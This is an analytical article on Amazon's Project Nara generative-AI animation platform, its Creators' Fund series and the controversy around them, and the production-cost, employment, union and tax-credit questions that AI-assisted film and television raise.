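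Owning a film also doesn't mean owning everything in it. A production may have licensed a song, a painting on a wall or a few seconds of news footage for that film only. Contracts with actors and writers may restrict other uses, and the people who signed them decades ago couldn't have anticipated AI training. Amazon doesn't own every film MGM made, either. Warner Bros. now owns *The Wizard of Oz* and most of the other films MGM made before 1986.

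Owning the training data doesn't make Amazon the owner of whatever the model generates. If a new clip clearly shows an existing Amazon character, the copyright in that character still applies. But a new character that the model generates from a prompt has no human author, even if Amazon owns every picture the model trained on.

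## Who gets access, and what have they made?

In the press release that TV Series Finale reproduced, Amazon limits Nara to its own studio and the creators it selects for the GenAI Creators' Fund, but doesn't explain why. The platform is unfinished, which is reason enough to limit the number of users. The studio may also worry that anyone with a login could generate Amazon's characters using an in-house model trained on them.

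### What the Fund offers

The Fund is for three groups, and Amazon offers each of them something different.

| Group | What Amazon offers | Known recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Professional filmmakers | Help with developing ways to work with generative AI | Probably Jorge R. Gutierrez, who has left |
| Creators with large online audiences but no access to professional tools | Grants for proofs of concept and short films | Probably pocket.watch and BuzzFeed Studios |
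| Startups building production technology | Expertise from the studio and AWS, which can test the technology against real film workflows | None named |

The last column is partly guesswork because Amazon didn't say which group each of its first three series belonged to. BuzzFeed Studios and pocket.watch are also established companies, so neither is an obvious example of a creator who lacked professional tools.

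A proof of concept is a small test made before anyone pays for the full project. For a cartoon, it might be two minutes of finished animation that show whether the designs and jokes work. A grant pays for this test, while a greenlight is a separate and much larger commitment to pay for the series.

In its press release, Amazon promised startups only expertise and validation, and Broadcast describes the offer in the same way. But TheWrap reports that startups get the same help as online creators, who receive grants, and AfroTech includes startups among the recipients of funding and AI tools. The press release is the more reliable source, so a startup probably shouldn't count on money or access to Nara.

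Validation could still be useful to a startup. Suppose it sells software that separates a character's fur from the background. It can easily find a few clips where the software works well, but a compositor on a real episode would soon find out whether the edges flicker in the rain and whether the files open properly in Nuke. Amazon would get an early look at a possible supplier, and AWS might gain a customer. But the startup would take a risk by showing its technology to a company that builds similar tools.

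### What Amazon hasn't disclosed

The Decoder notes that Amazon hasn't disclosed the size of the grants. As of early December 2026, Amazon also doesn't appear to have published an application form, a deadline or selection criteria. Amazon called the May series the "first round" of greenlit projects, but it doesn't seem to have announced another.

The first participants apparently got in through private pitches and negotiations, which is how studios usually buy series. Gutierrez said that his series went from first pitch to greenlight in two months. Loryn Brantz, whose cupcake character is at the centre of a dispute described below, learned from a leak that BuzzFeed was in talks. The grants seem to be for people like an animator with a million YouTube subscribers and no agent, but such a person has no obvious way to ask for one.

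Amazon chose the three series from the beta testers' shorts, but it's unclear how many teams, if any, it turned down. If there are many rejected shorts that the public hasn't seen, the three winners are a flattering sample of what people can make with Nara.

Amazon hasn't published the ownership terms either, so it is unclear who owns the character and the finished short, whether a creator can take a rejected project to another studio, and whether Amazon may train its models on the creator's designs. Amazon has said that other AI models won't absorb material made with its tools, but that leaves open whether its own models may. If a contract transferred a character to Amazon, the character would presumably become part of the intellectual property that Amazon uses for training.

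Even a creator who kept all the rights might find it hard to leave Project Nara halfway through a series. The Maya scenes and Nuke files would still open elsewhere, but the creator would have to match the existing shots without Amazon's in-house models.

### The three series

*Cupcake & Friends*, from BuzzFeed Studios, is about a cupcake whose sleepover with her friends keeps taking unexpected turns. Its star is Cuppy, from BuzzFeed's web series *The Good Advice Cupcake*. Amazon didn't mention the connection in its announcement, but BuzzFeed has since confirmed it.

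*Love, Diana Music Hunters* comes from Albie Hecht, the chief content officer of the children's media company pocket.watch and a former president of entertainment at Nickelodeon. It is inspired by Diana, a pocket.watch partner whom Amazon calls the most followed girl in the world on YouTube. It follows a young K-pop band that travels through space to Planet Goo, where it has to perform a concert to bring back music and save the aliens.

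In *Punky Duck*, a punk duck and his best friend, Smiley Cat, stumble through an exaggerated Los Angeles full of giant monsters, criminal robots and telenovela-style family drama. They try to do the right thing and usually fail. Its creator, Gutierrez, previously made the film *The Book of Life* and the series *El Tigre* and *Maya and the Three*.

Two of Amazon's first three choices were brands that already had an audience, and only *Punky Duck* was an original. One might have expected cheaper production to lead to more new ideas, since Cheng has argued that high costs stop studios from taking risks.

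According to The Decoder, Cheng told Variety that all three projects involve human actors and voice talent. BuzzFeed has said that people would also develop the writing, storytelling and animation of *Cupcake & Friends*, with AI as a "creation tool". It hasn't explained how the work is divided, but if animators control the movement, AI may mostly be turning their rough scenes into finished-looking pictures.

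In May, The Decoder described all three series as already in production, and Drop Media reported that the teams had developed them using Nara. Amazon had not set premiere dates, and there is no sign that it has since scheduled or cancelled *Cupcake & Friends* or *Love, Diana Music Hunters*. Six months without news isn't unusual for an animated series, though it is a little more surprising for teams that made their pilots in weeks. *Punky Duck* will almost certainly not go ahead, because its creator has said he won't make it.

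### Why Gutierrez joined and left

Gutierrez's involvement surprised the animation world much more than that of the two companies. Cartoon Brew's *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects* cites his very personal style and outspoken support for artists. He had also criticised generative AI on social media in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*.

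Gutierrez answered the first criticism by calling the series "a big experiment" and promising to be as cautious as possible with AI. He told Cartoon Brew that his goal was "artists driving tech, and not the other way around". He also had a more practical reason, which was that he had spent years developing projects at most of the older studios, while Amazon had agreed to make an original series within two months. He conceded that the experiment might not work in a statement to the Los Angeles Times, quoted in C21Media's *Cuppy creator slams BuzzFeed Studios over Amazon AI animation based on character*.

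His explanation only intensified the argument, according to Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans*. Besides the threat to jobs and the use of copyrighted artwork, critics objected to AI's environmental impact and the poor quality of the pictures. They also objected that Gutierrez, as a respected artist, would make AI animation look acceptable and speed up its adoption.

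The criticism of Gutierrez became personal, and someone briefly changed his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout". On Thursday 28 May, he wrote that he would leave the comments open so people could vent, but would report death threats and any threats against his wife and son. Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program* reproduces the post.

In posts that day, Guillermo del Toro, who had produced *The Book of Life*, promoted the Mexican stop-motion film *I Am Frankelda* and praised animation "made by humans for humans". He didn't name Gutierrez, but Kotaku (2026) presents the posts as part of the disappointment among Gutierrez's peers.

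On Friday 29 May, two days after the announcement, Gutierrez wrote that he was leaving "the AI program at Amazon" and would not make *Punky Duck*. He apologised to the people he had upset and promised to do better. He said he had intended to show new and experienced artists driving the technology. He didn't say he had changed his mind about that aim, and Jamie Lang, the editor of Cartoon Brew, noted that Gutierrez hadn't explained why he was leaving. The backlash is the obvious explanation, but it's impossible to tell how much the arguments and the threats each contributed.

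Lang reported that Amazon hadn't commented publicly on his departure, and the company didn't immediately answer TheWrap's request for comment. Cheng had already defended the programme in general terms, telling Variety that "we're human-centric" and that AI would allow films and shows that weren't possible before. The A.V. Club's *Web series creator reasonably disgusted that her show was sold to Amazon* quotes those remarks with some scorn.

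Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found criticism on seven platforms, with activity peaking on the day Gutierrez withdrew (*Reactionary Fandoms Post Outrage at Amazon MGM Studios’ AI-Assisted Animation Program*, 2026). His announcement had 4.1 million views on X. Graphika doesn't give the number of critical posts or compare them with supportive ones, and Gutierrez himself wrote that many people were happy for him. The figures are good evidence of an intense reaction among animation fans, but little evidence of whether parents would refuse to put on an AI-assisted cartoon.

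### The dispute over the cupcake

Brantz created Cuppy while working at BuzzFeed. On the day of Amazon's announcement, she wrote on Instagram that she was "horrified and disgusted" and called the project "an assault on artists everywhere". She said BuzzFeed had repeatedly assured her that it would do nothing with Cuppy without her input, but had offered her no legal protection and insisted she would never need any.

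After news of the talks leaked, she pleaded with BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, not to go ahead. She says he tried to persuade her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and she refused. She asked the public to boycott BuzzFeed and all animation made with AI.

BuzzFeed replied in a statement to Cartoon Brew that it would have loved to involve her. It said it had told her that people would remain at the core of the project, but that she was "categorically opposed" to AI in any form. The company said it respected that choice, but that her opposition "cannot determine how BuzzFeed develops IP that it owns" or take work away from the other people on the series.

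The two accounts agree that BuzzFeed and Brantz discussed the project before the announcement, that she objected to it, and that BuzzFeed went ahead. An invitation and a non-disclosure agreement are also compatible, since companies often require secrecy before sharing details of an unannounced series. But BuzzFeed's statement doesn't address the alleged promise, which is the most serious part of her complaint.

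*Amazon Is Making an AI-Animated Good Advice Cupcake TV Show* (Klee, 2026) calls Brantz the character's original creator, but BuzzFeed calls her "one of the people who worked to bring Cuppy to life" while she was a full-time employee. Her employment would normally make Cuppy a work made for hire, so BuzzFeed probably didn't need her permission. Her moral complaint can still be right, since a company can break a promise that isn't legally enforceable.

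BuzzFeed also compared its use of AI to Walt Disney adopting Xerox technology to make "inbetweening" easier. Inbetweening is drawing the frames between an animator's main poses, which people still did after Disney adopted the technology. Brantz called the comparison offensive and pointed out that the Xerox machines only transferred finished lines, so artists "didn't need to draw everything twice".

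She is right about the machines. Disney used them to copy pencil drawings onto the transparent sheets that went under the camera, which inkers had done by hand. But the machines replaced tracing, while a video model can generate the movement itself. Many inkers also lost their jobs, so the example isn't very reassuring even if you accept BuzzFeed's comparison.

### Should artists take part?

Artists who work with an unfinished tool can change it. The pose controls on *Flicker* exist because Amazon's artists were unhappy with the generated characters. Without artists on the project, Amazon's engineers might have decided the pictures were good enough. The pose controls are the best evidence for Gutierrez's idea of artists directing the technology.

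But Amazon also wanted better control over poses. If Gutierrez had asked the company to drop a model because of its training data, or to hire a minimum number of animators, agreeing would have cost Amazon money and brought it no obvious benefit. Amazon has published nothing that gives the Fund's creators a say in such decisions.

A simpler argument for joining is that an artist may wait years for a studio to approve an original series, and a series that gets made employs writers, designers and voice actors. Refusing also hurts those workers, as BuzzFeed argues about the other people working on *Cupcake & Friends*.

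Opponents can reply that a famous participant gives Amazon credibility with other artists, which it can't build itself. The endorsement is worth more the better known the participant is for handmade work, and a promise to be cautious doesn't reduce its value. Caution also doesn't help the people whose drawings may already be in an outside model's training data. However carefully Gutierrez might have limited what he asked a model to do, he couldn't have obtained their consent after the fact.

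Brantz also says that production assistants often become storytellers or producers, and that inbetweeners are artists in their own right. If software takes over the junior work, training the next generation of directors may become harder. That would be a problem even if the cartoons were good and every model used only licensed pictures.

Part of the disagreement is a collective action problem. Each artist can reasonably think that Amazon will go ahead anyway, so refusing only means losing a job. If everyone thinks that way, Amazon gets all the artists it wants. Public criticism gives each artist more reason to refuse.

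The pressure led Gutierrez to drop out. The A.V. Club's *Director Jorge Gutiérrez becomes inaugural dropout from Amazon's inaugural AI series* calls him perhaps the only creator of note in the programme. The pressure had no visible effect on BuzzFeed or pocket.watch. A company that owns a character has less to fear from other artists' disapproval than someone who has to work with them, so this kind of pressure may drive out the artists most likely to argue with Amazon and leave the brand owners.

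Lang (2026), in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*, reports that Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, suggested artists take part but urged them to negotiate over consent, credit and pay. He left questions about displaced jobs mostly unanswered. Brantz's experience supports his advice on consent. She says she had assurances but no contract. A written veto would have protected her whatever she thought of AI.

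But negotiation works best for people with something to withhold. An established director can ask for a veto, but a junior designer probably can't, and neither can help a colleague whose job has disappeared. Based on what is public so far, individual artists who join can influence how Nara works, but not whose pictures trained its models or how many people a production hires. Changing those things would probably take a union or many artists acting together.

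### What has reached Prime Video

None of the Fund's series appears to have premiered. Amazon has released only a teaser for *Flicker*, a short made by its own team. The writer and director, Cris Fudge, based it on something his wife saw in a library, where an older woman was going from table to table switching the desk lamps on and off until a librarian made her leave. In the film, Fudge imagines that someone had cared enough to help her. Amazon says making it helped define "a service", which is very likely Nara.

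The best-known AI series on Prime Video, *Castle Walls*, came from outside Amazon. AI Yapım, the AI subsidiary of the Turkish company Ay Yapım, based the historical drama on the legend of Alamut, a mountain fortress. Its two 15-minute episodes premiered worldwide on 12 August 2026.

TodoTV News (2026) describes the production in an article that reads like the producer's own announcement. Two experienced television writers, Kerem Deren and Çisil Hazal Tenim, wrote the script, and artists drew the characters and locations by hand. The team used AI to improve its prompts and an in-house system to make storyboards. AI Yapım developed the main video model, a diffusion model called AYDNA. Human voice artists dubbed the series in every language.

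The tools also changed quickly between the two episodes. The team built the first episode shot by shot with inpainting, then added newer generators for the second. GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin's Creed lore* puts the episodes roughly two years apart in AI development and says the difference is visible on screen.

AI Yapım says it trained AYDNA, the series' main model, only on Ay Yapım's licensed catalogue. If so, AYDNA avoids the dispute over unlicensed training data. But the claim doesn't cover the newer generators used in the second episode, and neither article names them or gives the source of their training data. Parts of the series may therefore have been made with models trained on unlicensed work.

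"Fully AI-generated" is also an exaggeration, because people wrote the script, drew the designs and recorded the voices. Whether *Castle Walls* was a first depends on how the claim is worded. Variety's *AI-Generated Turkish Series ‘Castle Walls’ Launches on Prime Video* (2026) says only that it is "being touted as" the first such show to premiere worldwide on a major streaming service. Brower (2026), in *Amazon's First AI-Made TV Show; Netflix's Next Film Boss*, calls Prime Video the first major streaming platform to distribute a fully AI-generated series. GamesBeat's broader claim, that this is the first entirely AI-created television show anywhere, would be much harder to establish.

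AI Yapım almost certainly didn't use Nara. None of these sources reports that it did, and the producer credits its own model and storyboard system. The first episode also probably dates from before Amazon began recruiting designers for its creative suite in August 2025. *Castle Walls* is therefore evidence that Prime Video is willing to stream AI-made drama, but not of what Nara can do.

Barmack reports that Amazon has also acquired an AI-generated film spun off from *Çukur*, Ay Yapım's hit crime series. Kelly Day, who runs Prime Video's international business, told a television conference in London in September that AI was the industry's next shift and "the biggest yet" (Priestley, 2026, *Prime Video exec sets out vision for AI in the creative industries*).

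## Does it make production faster and cheaper, and what happens to jobs?

The only public figures on how fast people can work with Nara come from the first three animated series, and they conflict. "I think we gave them only like five weeks to make something," Cheng said in his 27 May keynote, as quoted in Next TMT's *Amazon AI chief Albert Cheng to Hollywood*. The Decoder, drawing on Variety, reports that each team had five weeks to make a pilot. But Masunaga reports in the Los Angeles Times that the testers had eight weeks to make an animated short.

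The five-week and eight-week figures may both be right. Gutierrez said he went from first pitch to greenlight in two months, so eight weeks could cover the whole process and five weeks the production. Or Cheng may have been giving a rough figure from memory. The five-week figure appears in more places, but it seems to come from Amazon each time, so the repetition adds little confidence.

The length of the finished films matters more than the three-week difference, and Amazon doesn't appear to have published it. In children's animation, a pilot is often a full 11-minute episode, while a short might last two minutes. At four seconds a shot, an 11-minute pilot has 165 shots, so a team would have to finish almost seven a day to be done in 25 working days. For a two-minute short, which has 30 shots, the team would have to finish just over one a day.

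A conventional 11-minute cartoon commonly takes six months to a year from script to delivery, with several episodes in progress at once. If the teams made full episodes in five weeks, they worked roughly five to ten times faster. But a simple style and a practised team can save as much time as a new tool, and some cartoons were quick to make long before generative AI. The creators of *South Park* spent about three months on their first episode in 1996, using paper cut-outs. Their studio later made 22-minute episodes in six days with the animation software Maya.

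Two of the three teams also had a head start, since Cuppy and Diana already existed. The size of the teams is unclear. In her interview, Masunaga reminded Cheng that he had mentioned production crews of more than 100 people, though she didn't identify the productions. If a pilot had a crew of 100, five weeks would amount to 500 weeks of work for one person, or almost a year for ten people.

For live action, Cheng wants to shorten the wait between seasons. He told a television conference that big shows like *Fallout* take 24 months to produce and lose a lot of their audience in that time, Broadcast reports. AI can shorten only some of those months. If a fraction f of the schedule becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the new schedule is this fraction of the old one:

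(1 − f) + f / s

If effects account for 10 of the 24 months and don't overlap with other work, making them ten times faster would cut the schedule to 15 months. Even instant effects would leave 14 months, because people would still have to write the scripts, film the actors and edit the episodes.

### How much cheaper?

When Masunaga asked how much AI could reduce a show's budget, Cheng thought it could bring a show "to half the cost, [or] to almost a fifth of the cost". That is a forecast of a saving between 50% and nearly 80%. Cheng didn't say whether he meant cartoons or live action, or which budget he was comparing with. It's also unclear whether his estimate includes the cost of building Nara or of computing, which one part of Amazon buys from another.

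The same arithmetic applies to budgets as to schedules. If AI affects 60% of a budget and cuts that part by three-quarters, the show still costs 55% of the original. To bring the cost down to a fifth of the original, AI would have to affect at least 80% of the budget, even if the AI work were free. That is conceivable for a cartoon, where most of the money pays people to make pictures, but much harder to imagine for a drama with well-known actors and physical sets.

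### What happened on *House of David*

The most detailed figures come from Jon Erwin's biblical dramas for Prime Video, which have no reported link to Nara.

In the first season of *House of David*, 73 of the 850 effects shots involved AI, according to UBC Allard Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* reports that the number rose to between 350 and 400 in the second season.

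By the end, the team was combining 10 to 15 main tools. mxdwn reports that the first-season tools included Midjourney, Runway and Kling, alongside familiar programs such as Unreal Engine, Nuke and After Effects. For Goliath's origin story, the crew filmed actors against green screens and generated the rain, mountains and winged angels around them. In the second season, they used AI to enlarge crowds to thousands of people.

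Runway says in its customer story, *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes*, that the Goliath scene took a couple of weeks with its tools instead of four to five months. It also claims a saving of about five months, which is more than those figures allow. Even a saving of three or four months on one difficult scene would be large.

Jeff Thomas, who directed two second-season episodes, said each episode cost less than $5 million, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. Studios had supposedly agreed that such a show needed $12 million to $15 million an episode. If so, each episode cost at most 33% to 42% of the expected amount, which is within Cheng's range. Erwin declined to disclose the budget.

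AI probably explains only part of the difference. Chattaway reports that Erwin said the whole first season cost less than a single episode of some larger streaming shows. But only about one in twelve of that season's effects shots involved AI, so other choices must have saved a lot of money too. A fair test would compare two similar seasons by the same team, one with AI and one without, but nobody has published such a comparison.

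### A biblical epic in a week

Erwin's next production, *The Old Stories: Moses*, used AI much more heavily. He had the idea over Christmas, wrote the script in January and made a four-minute trailer entirely with AI. Amazon greenlit the three-episode series that month. According to TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up*, the team prepared for three weeks and shot for one week in March. The first episodes reached viewers in May.

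The Miami Herald reports that preparation alone would previously have taken six months. The crew worked on a soundstage in front of a 360-degree wall of screens. Erwin used models from Kling and Luma to generate the water for the parting of the Red Sea in less than an hour, and tried 18 versions. Ben Kingsley, who plays Moses, could then react to a tidal wave on the wall. The team used AI to turn cardboard boxes into carved palace columns, and 20 extras became a crowd of hundreds.

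This method saves time partly by changing the order of work. Artists showed nearly finished sequences to the cast and director while they were still on the stage.

Erwin says such methods are three to five times faster and cost less than 30% as much. He is well placed to know, but he also runs an Amazon-backed company that rents these facilities to other studios. Kingsley also had only a short gap in his schedule, so the shoot would have had to be quick with or without AI.

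### Small teams and handmade work

Seitz reports that, according to David Bianchi, the renders for his clip of three minutes and 38 seconds cost about $2,500 and four people spent more than 200 hours on it. Bianchi estimated that filming it conventionally would have cost $1.5 million to $2 million.

If the 200 hours are the team's total and an hour of their time is worth $75, the labour cost $15,000, six times as much as the renders. The clip would then have cost about 1% of the conventional estimate of $1.5 million. Most of the saving came from doing without a cast, crew and sets. A small company would probably never have spent $1.5 million on a clip of three and a half minutes.

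Bianchi's team spent about 55 minutes on each finished second. At that rate, an 11-minute cartoon would take around 600 hours, or five weeks for three people. Amazon's deadline is therefore believable even for a small team, at least if the team accepts the sort of pictures current models produce.

The short film *Catacombs* also took a lot of human time. Kévin Mendiboure made it alone in 242 hours, or about six 40-hour weeks, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). He averaged one generation every four and a half minutes, including the time spent judging the results.

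Nara's artists may work as the *Flicker* team did, drawing, modelling and posing the characters before using AI. The closest comparison is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short by former Pixar storyboard artist Connie He. Her team animated every frame, then used Google DeepMind models to apply a hand-drawn style. Connie He told TheWrap that this probably made the film more expensive than ordinary animation, though she wasn't trying to save money.

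Handmade designs and 3D scenes give directors control and strengthen a copyright claim, but they take much of the time that AI is supposed to save. A production that keeps every traditional step and adds AI at the end could easily cost more than one made without AI. To get near a fifth of the usual cost, Amazon would have to drop or greatly shorten some of the artists' work.

### Do smaller crews on more shows mean more jobs?

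Cheng expects smaller crews but more jobs overall. He told Masunaga that a studio could make more productions in less time, so people would move from one job to the next more quickly and "your job totals are actually going to be bigger". Erwin similarly believes that high costs and long schedules threaten jobs more than AI does, because they stop studios from approving shows.

The total amount of work is:

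weeks of work = number of shows × people per crew × weeks per show

Suppose a studio makes ten shows a year, each employing 200 people for 40 weeks. If AI cuts crews by half and schedules to a quarter of their length, each show provides an eighth as much work, so the studio would need to make 80 shows a year to provide the same total amount of work. But if each show costs a fifth as much, the same budget pays for only 50. Only the two cost levels behind this example come from Cheng, and the other numbers are illustrative.

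| | Shows | People per crew | Weeks per show | Jobs | Weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 200 | 40 | 2,000 | 80,000 |
| Shows at half the cost | 20 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Shows at a fifth of the cost | 50 | 100 | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Enough shows to keep work level | 80 | 100 | 10 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

At a fifth of the cost, the studio fills two and a half times as many jobs, as Cheng predicts, but offers 37.5% less work because each job lasts 10 weeks instead of 40. That is enough work for 1,250 people at 40 weeks each, down from 2,000. Someone who wants to work 40 weeks a year now has to find four jobs and risks unpaid weeks between them. Short jobs can also make it harder to qualify for union health insurance, which usually depends on hours or earnings.

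The result would change if schedules shrank less. If crews halved but schedules shrank only by half, each show would provide a quarter as much work, and five times as many shows would mean 25% more work in total. Cheng's argument would therefore be right only if the number of shows grows faster than the work on each one shrinks.

One can also work out the total from the budget:

weeks of work = budget × share spent on crew pay / average weekly pay

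On a fixed budget, making more shows doesn't create more work unless a larger share of the money goes to the crew or the average pay falls. Suppose the ten original shows cost $400 million, half of it for crew pay at an average of $2,500 a week. That pays for the 80,000 weeks in the table. The 50 cheaper shows together cost the same $400 million, but at the same pay their 50,000 weeks of work cost only $125 million, so the crew's share falls from 50% to 31%. The rest might go to computing, software or famous actors.

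The effect on jobs therefore depends on what AI replaces. If AI saves a production the cost of flying to Greece, the studio can spend that money on crews for other shows. If it replaces compositors, the studio has to hire people elsewhere just to keep the total number of jobs the same. AI did some of both on *Moses*, where the crew never left Los Angeles and AI supplied most of the crowd.

Reports differ on the size of that crew, which makes the jobs hard to count. The Miami Herald gives a crew of 100 for *Moses*, but Erwin said the production employs 600 people in Los Angeles, according to TheWrap. He had earlier given the same figure for the first season of *House of David*, according to Broadcast. Perhaps 100 people worked on the stage and 500 elsewhere, or perhaps someone attached the older figure to the newer show. None of the reports gives how many weeks those people worked.

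### Will the savings go to more shows?

All of this assumes that Amazon keeps spending the same amount. Next TMT editor Daniel Frankel doubts it will. He points out that Cheng seemed to assume Amazon would keep spending more than $22 billion a year on video and music even if it didn't have to. Frankel also thought reassurance about jobs sounded odd from a company that had just laid off 30,000 people.

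Those layoffs took place across Amazon's business and include the 16,000 cuts that Broadcast describes as not directly tied to AI investment. They are weak evidence about film crews, because studios mostly hire crews for one production at a time. But they show that Amazon is willing to cut its payroll while it invests heavily elsewhere.

Filmmaker Justine Bateman argues that AI solves a problem Hollywood doesn't have. TheWrap quotes her as saying, "We have more workers than we have jobs." In her view, AI helps only executives who want wider profit margins. The Ankler reports that Los Angeles County lost 41,000 film and television jobs in three years, about a quarter of the total. Most of that loss probably had causes other than AI, including the 2023 strikes, the end of the streaming boom and cheaper filming elsewhere. But the shortage of work makes it harder for workers to refuse the terms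 a studio offers.

Erwin uses the same decline to support his case. When people worry about AI taking jobs in Los Angeles, he answers, "What jobs?" He argues that nobody would have made *Moses* without AI, so it shouldn't be compared with a more expensive version that would have employed more extras. This is a good answer for a single series, but it doesn't settle what happens to total employment, because Amazon might otherwise have spent the money on a different series with a larger crew.

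Cheng's best example is a script that studios now reject because a space battle would cost $20 million an episode. If AI makes the battle affordable, the writers, actors and editors of that series get work they wouldn't otherwise have. *Hollywood shouldn't fear AI* (Albergotti, 2026) similarly argues that cheaper effects can help more artists make more films.

In November, Amazon (2026) said it had expanded film production and doubled its investment in cast and crew since buying MGM in 2022, which is some evidence that it doesn't only want to make cuts. But most of that period came before Nara, and spending on cast and crew can rise because a few stars earn more. The number of people Amazon hires each year, and how many weeks they work, would be much better evidence.

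Even if the total amount of work doesn't fall, different people may get it. Studios have outsourced much of the work of cutting figures out of their backgrounds to countries such as India, where wages are lower. If a model does that job and a Los Angeles crew gets an extra series, employment rises in California and falls in India. Extras and junior artists are also more at risk of losing work than a director whose name helps to sell the show.

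### What the unions have won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, has a new contract that runs from May 2026 to May 2030. About 90% of voting members approved it, according to WGA (2026). The WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023. Under those rules, a studio can't treat AI as a writer or require a writer to use it, and must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

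Screen Daily reports that the 2026 contract also sets requirements for studios that want to license scripts, or films and series based on them, to generative AI systems. The rule may not help writers much with Nara, because Amazon trains models on its own intellectual property and could argue that it doesn't need to license that material to itself.

Actors in the union SAG-AFTRA ratified a four-year contract in June, according to AP. The contract adds restrictions on "synthetic performers", which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* defines as performers made entirely with generative AI and not copied from a particular person. RedShark News reports that a producer must show "significant additional value" before using one in place of a live actor or that actor's digital double. Disputes can go to arbitration.

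The union's leaders expect this rule to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. But if arbitrators accepted a lower price as value, most producers could easily meet the test. Cheng and Erwin say they don't want to replace actors, so the rule may not affect their current plans.

These contracts do little for most of the people whose work Nara could change. They don't cover modellers, animators or compositors. Even the writers and voice actors on a cartoon often work under separate agreements.

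The Animation Guild represents many animation artists, writers and technicians around Los Angeles. Before its last contract negotiations, it helped commission a survey of 300 entertainment executives. Three-quarters of them said generative AI had contributed to cutting or merging jobs in their part of the business. AI then became one of the main disputes in the talks. Members approved the resulting contract in December 2024, and it runs until July 2027.

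That contract requires studios to notify artists who will have to use generative AI and gives the artists a chance to discuss alternatives. It doesn't let them refuse, and it doesn't set a minimum crew size. Several members of the guild's negotiating committee opposed the deal because they thought its AI protections were too weak. It's unclear whether the crews on the Fund's series work under this contract.

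A minimum crew size would protect jobs on each show most directly, but it would prevent some of the savings that are supposed to pay for more shows. A guild could instead seek a minimum number of paid weeks, or a payment into its health plan for each AI-assisted episode. Either would address the problem of having more jobs but less work in each one.

### Tax credits for AI-assisted production

At AI on the Lot, Cheng called AI a "model that can bring production back to L.A." and urged the audience to campaign for "AI assisted tax incentives", Creative Tech Orbit reports. He argued that current incentives favour large productions and that smaller crews need support too. He told Masunaga that by early June Amazon had been talking to "a number of bodies" about the idea, but added, "The question is, who's going to take the ball?"

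In 2025 California raised the annual limit on its film and television tax credits to $750 million and made more kinds of animation eligible. Two of the program's rules help explain Cheng's complaint. A television series generally needs a budget of at least $1 million an episode, so a series that used AI to cut its costs from $3 million to $600,000 an episode could become ineligible. The state also ranks applicants by a "jobs ratio", which depends heavily on the wages they will pay per dollar of tax credit. A production that spends less on wages and more on computing would tend to score worse.

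The first rule seems easy to fix, because a lower minimum would help any small production, with or without AI. The second is harder to object to, because if the credit is meant to create work in California, the state has good reason to reward wages. Under a wage-based system, five small productions that together pay as much in wages as one large production could earn a similar total credit. A special credit for AI spending might mostly subsidise computing, some of it in data centres outside the state.

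AI production could also move work out of California as well as keep it there. Cheng told Masunaga that it can happen on a soundstage, so "we don't need to go to London". But London has soundstages too, and if AI can supply the scenery anywhere, a studio can film wherever crews are cheapest or subsidies are largest. California's main advantage would be its experienced workers, many of whom may leave the industry if they can't find enough work.

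According to Duke University's *AI & the Film Industry*, many states have commissioned studies showing that their film production incentives return less than they cost. Production spending in Georgia peaked in the 2022 fiscal year, and Marvel has since scaled back there as filming abroad became cheaper. A new tax credit in California could lead other places to offer their own, leaving taxpayers to pay for productions that might have come anyway.
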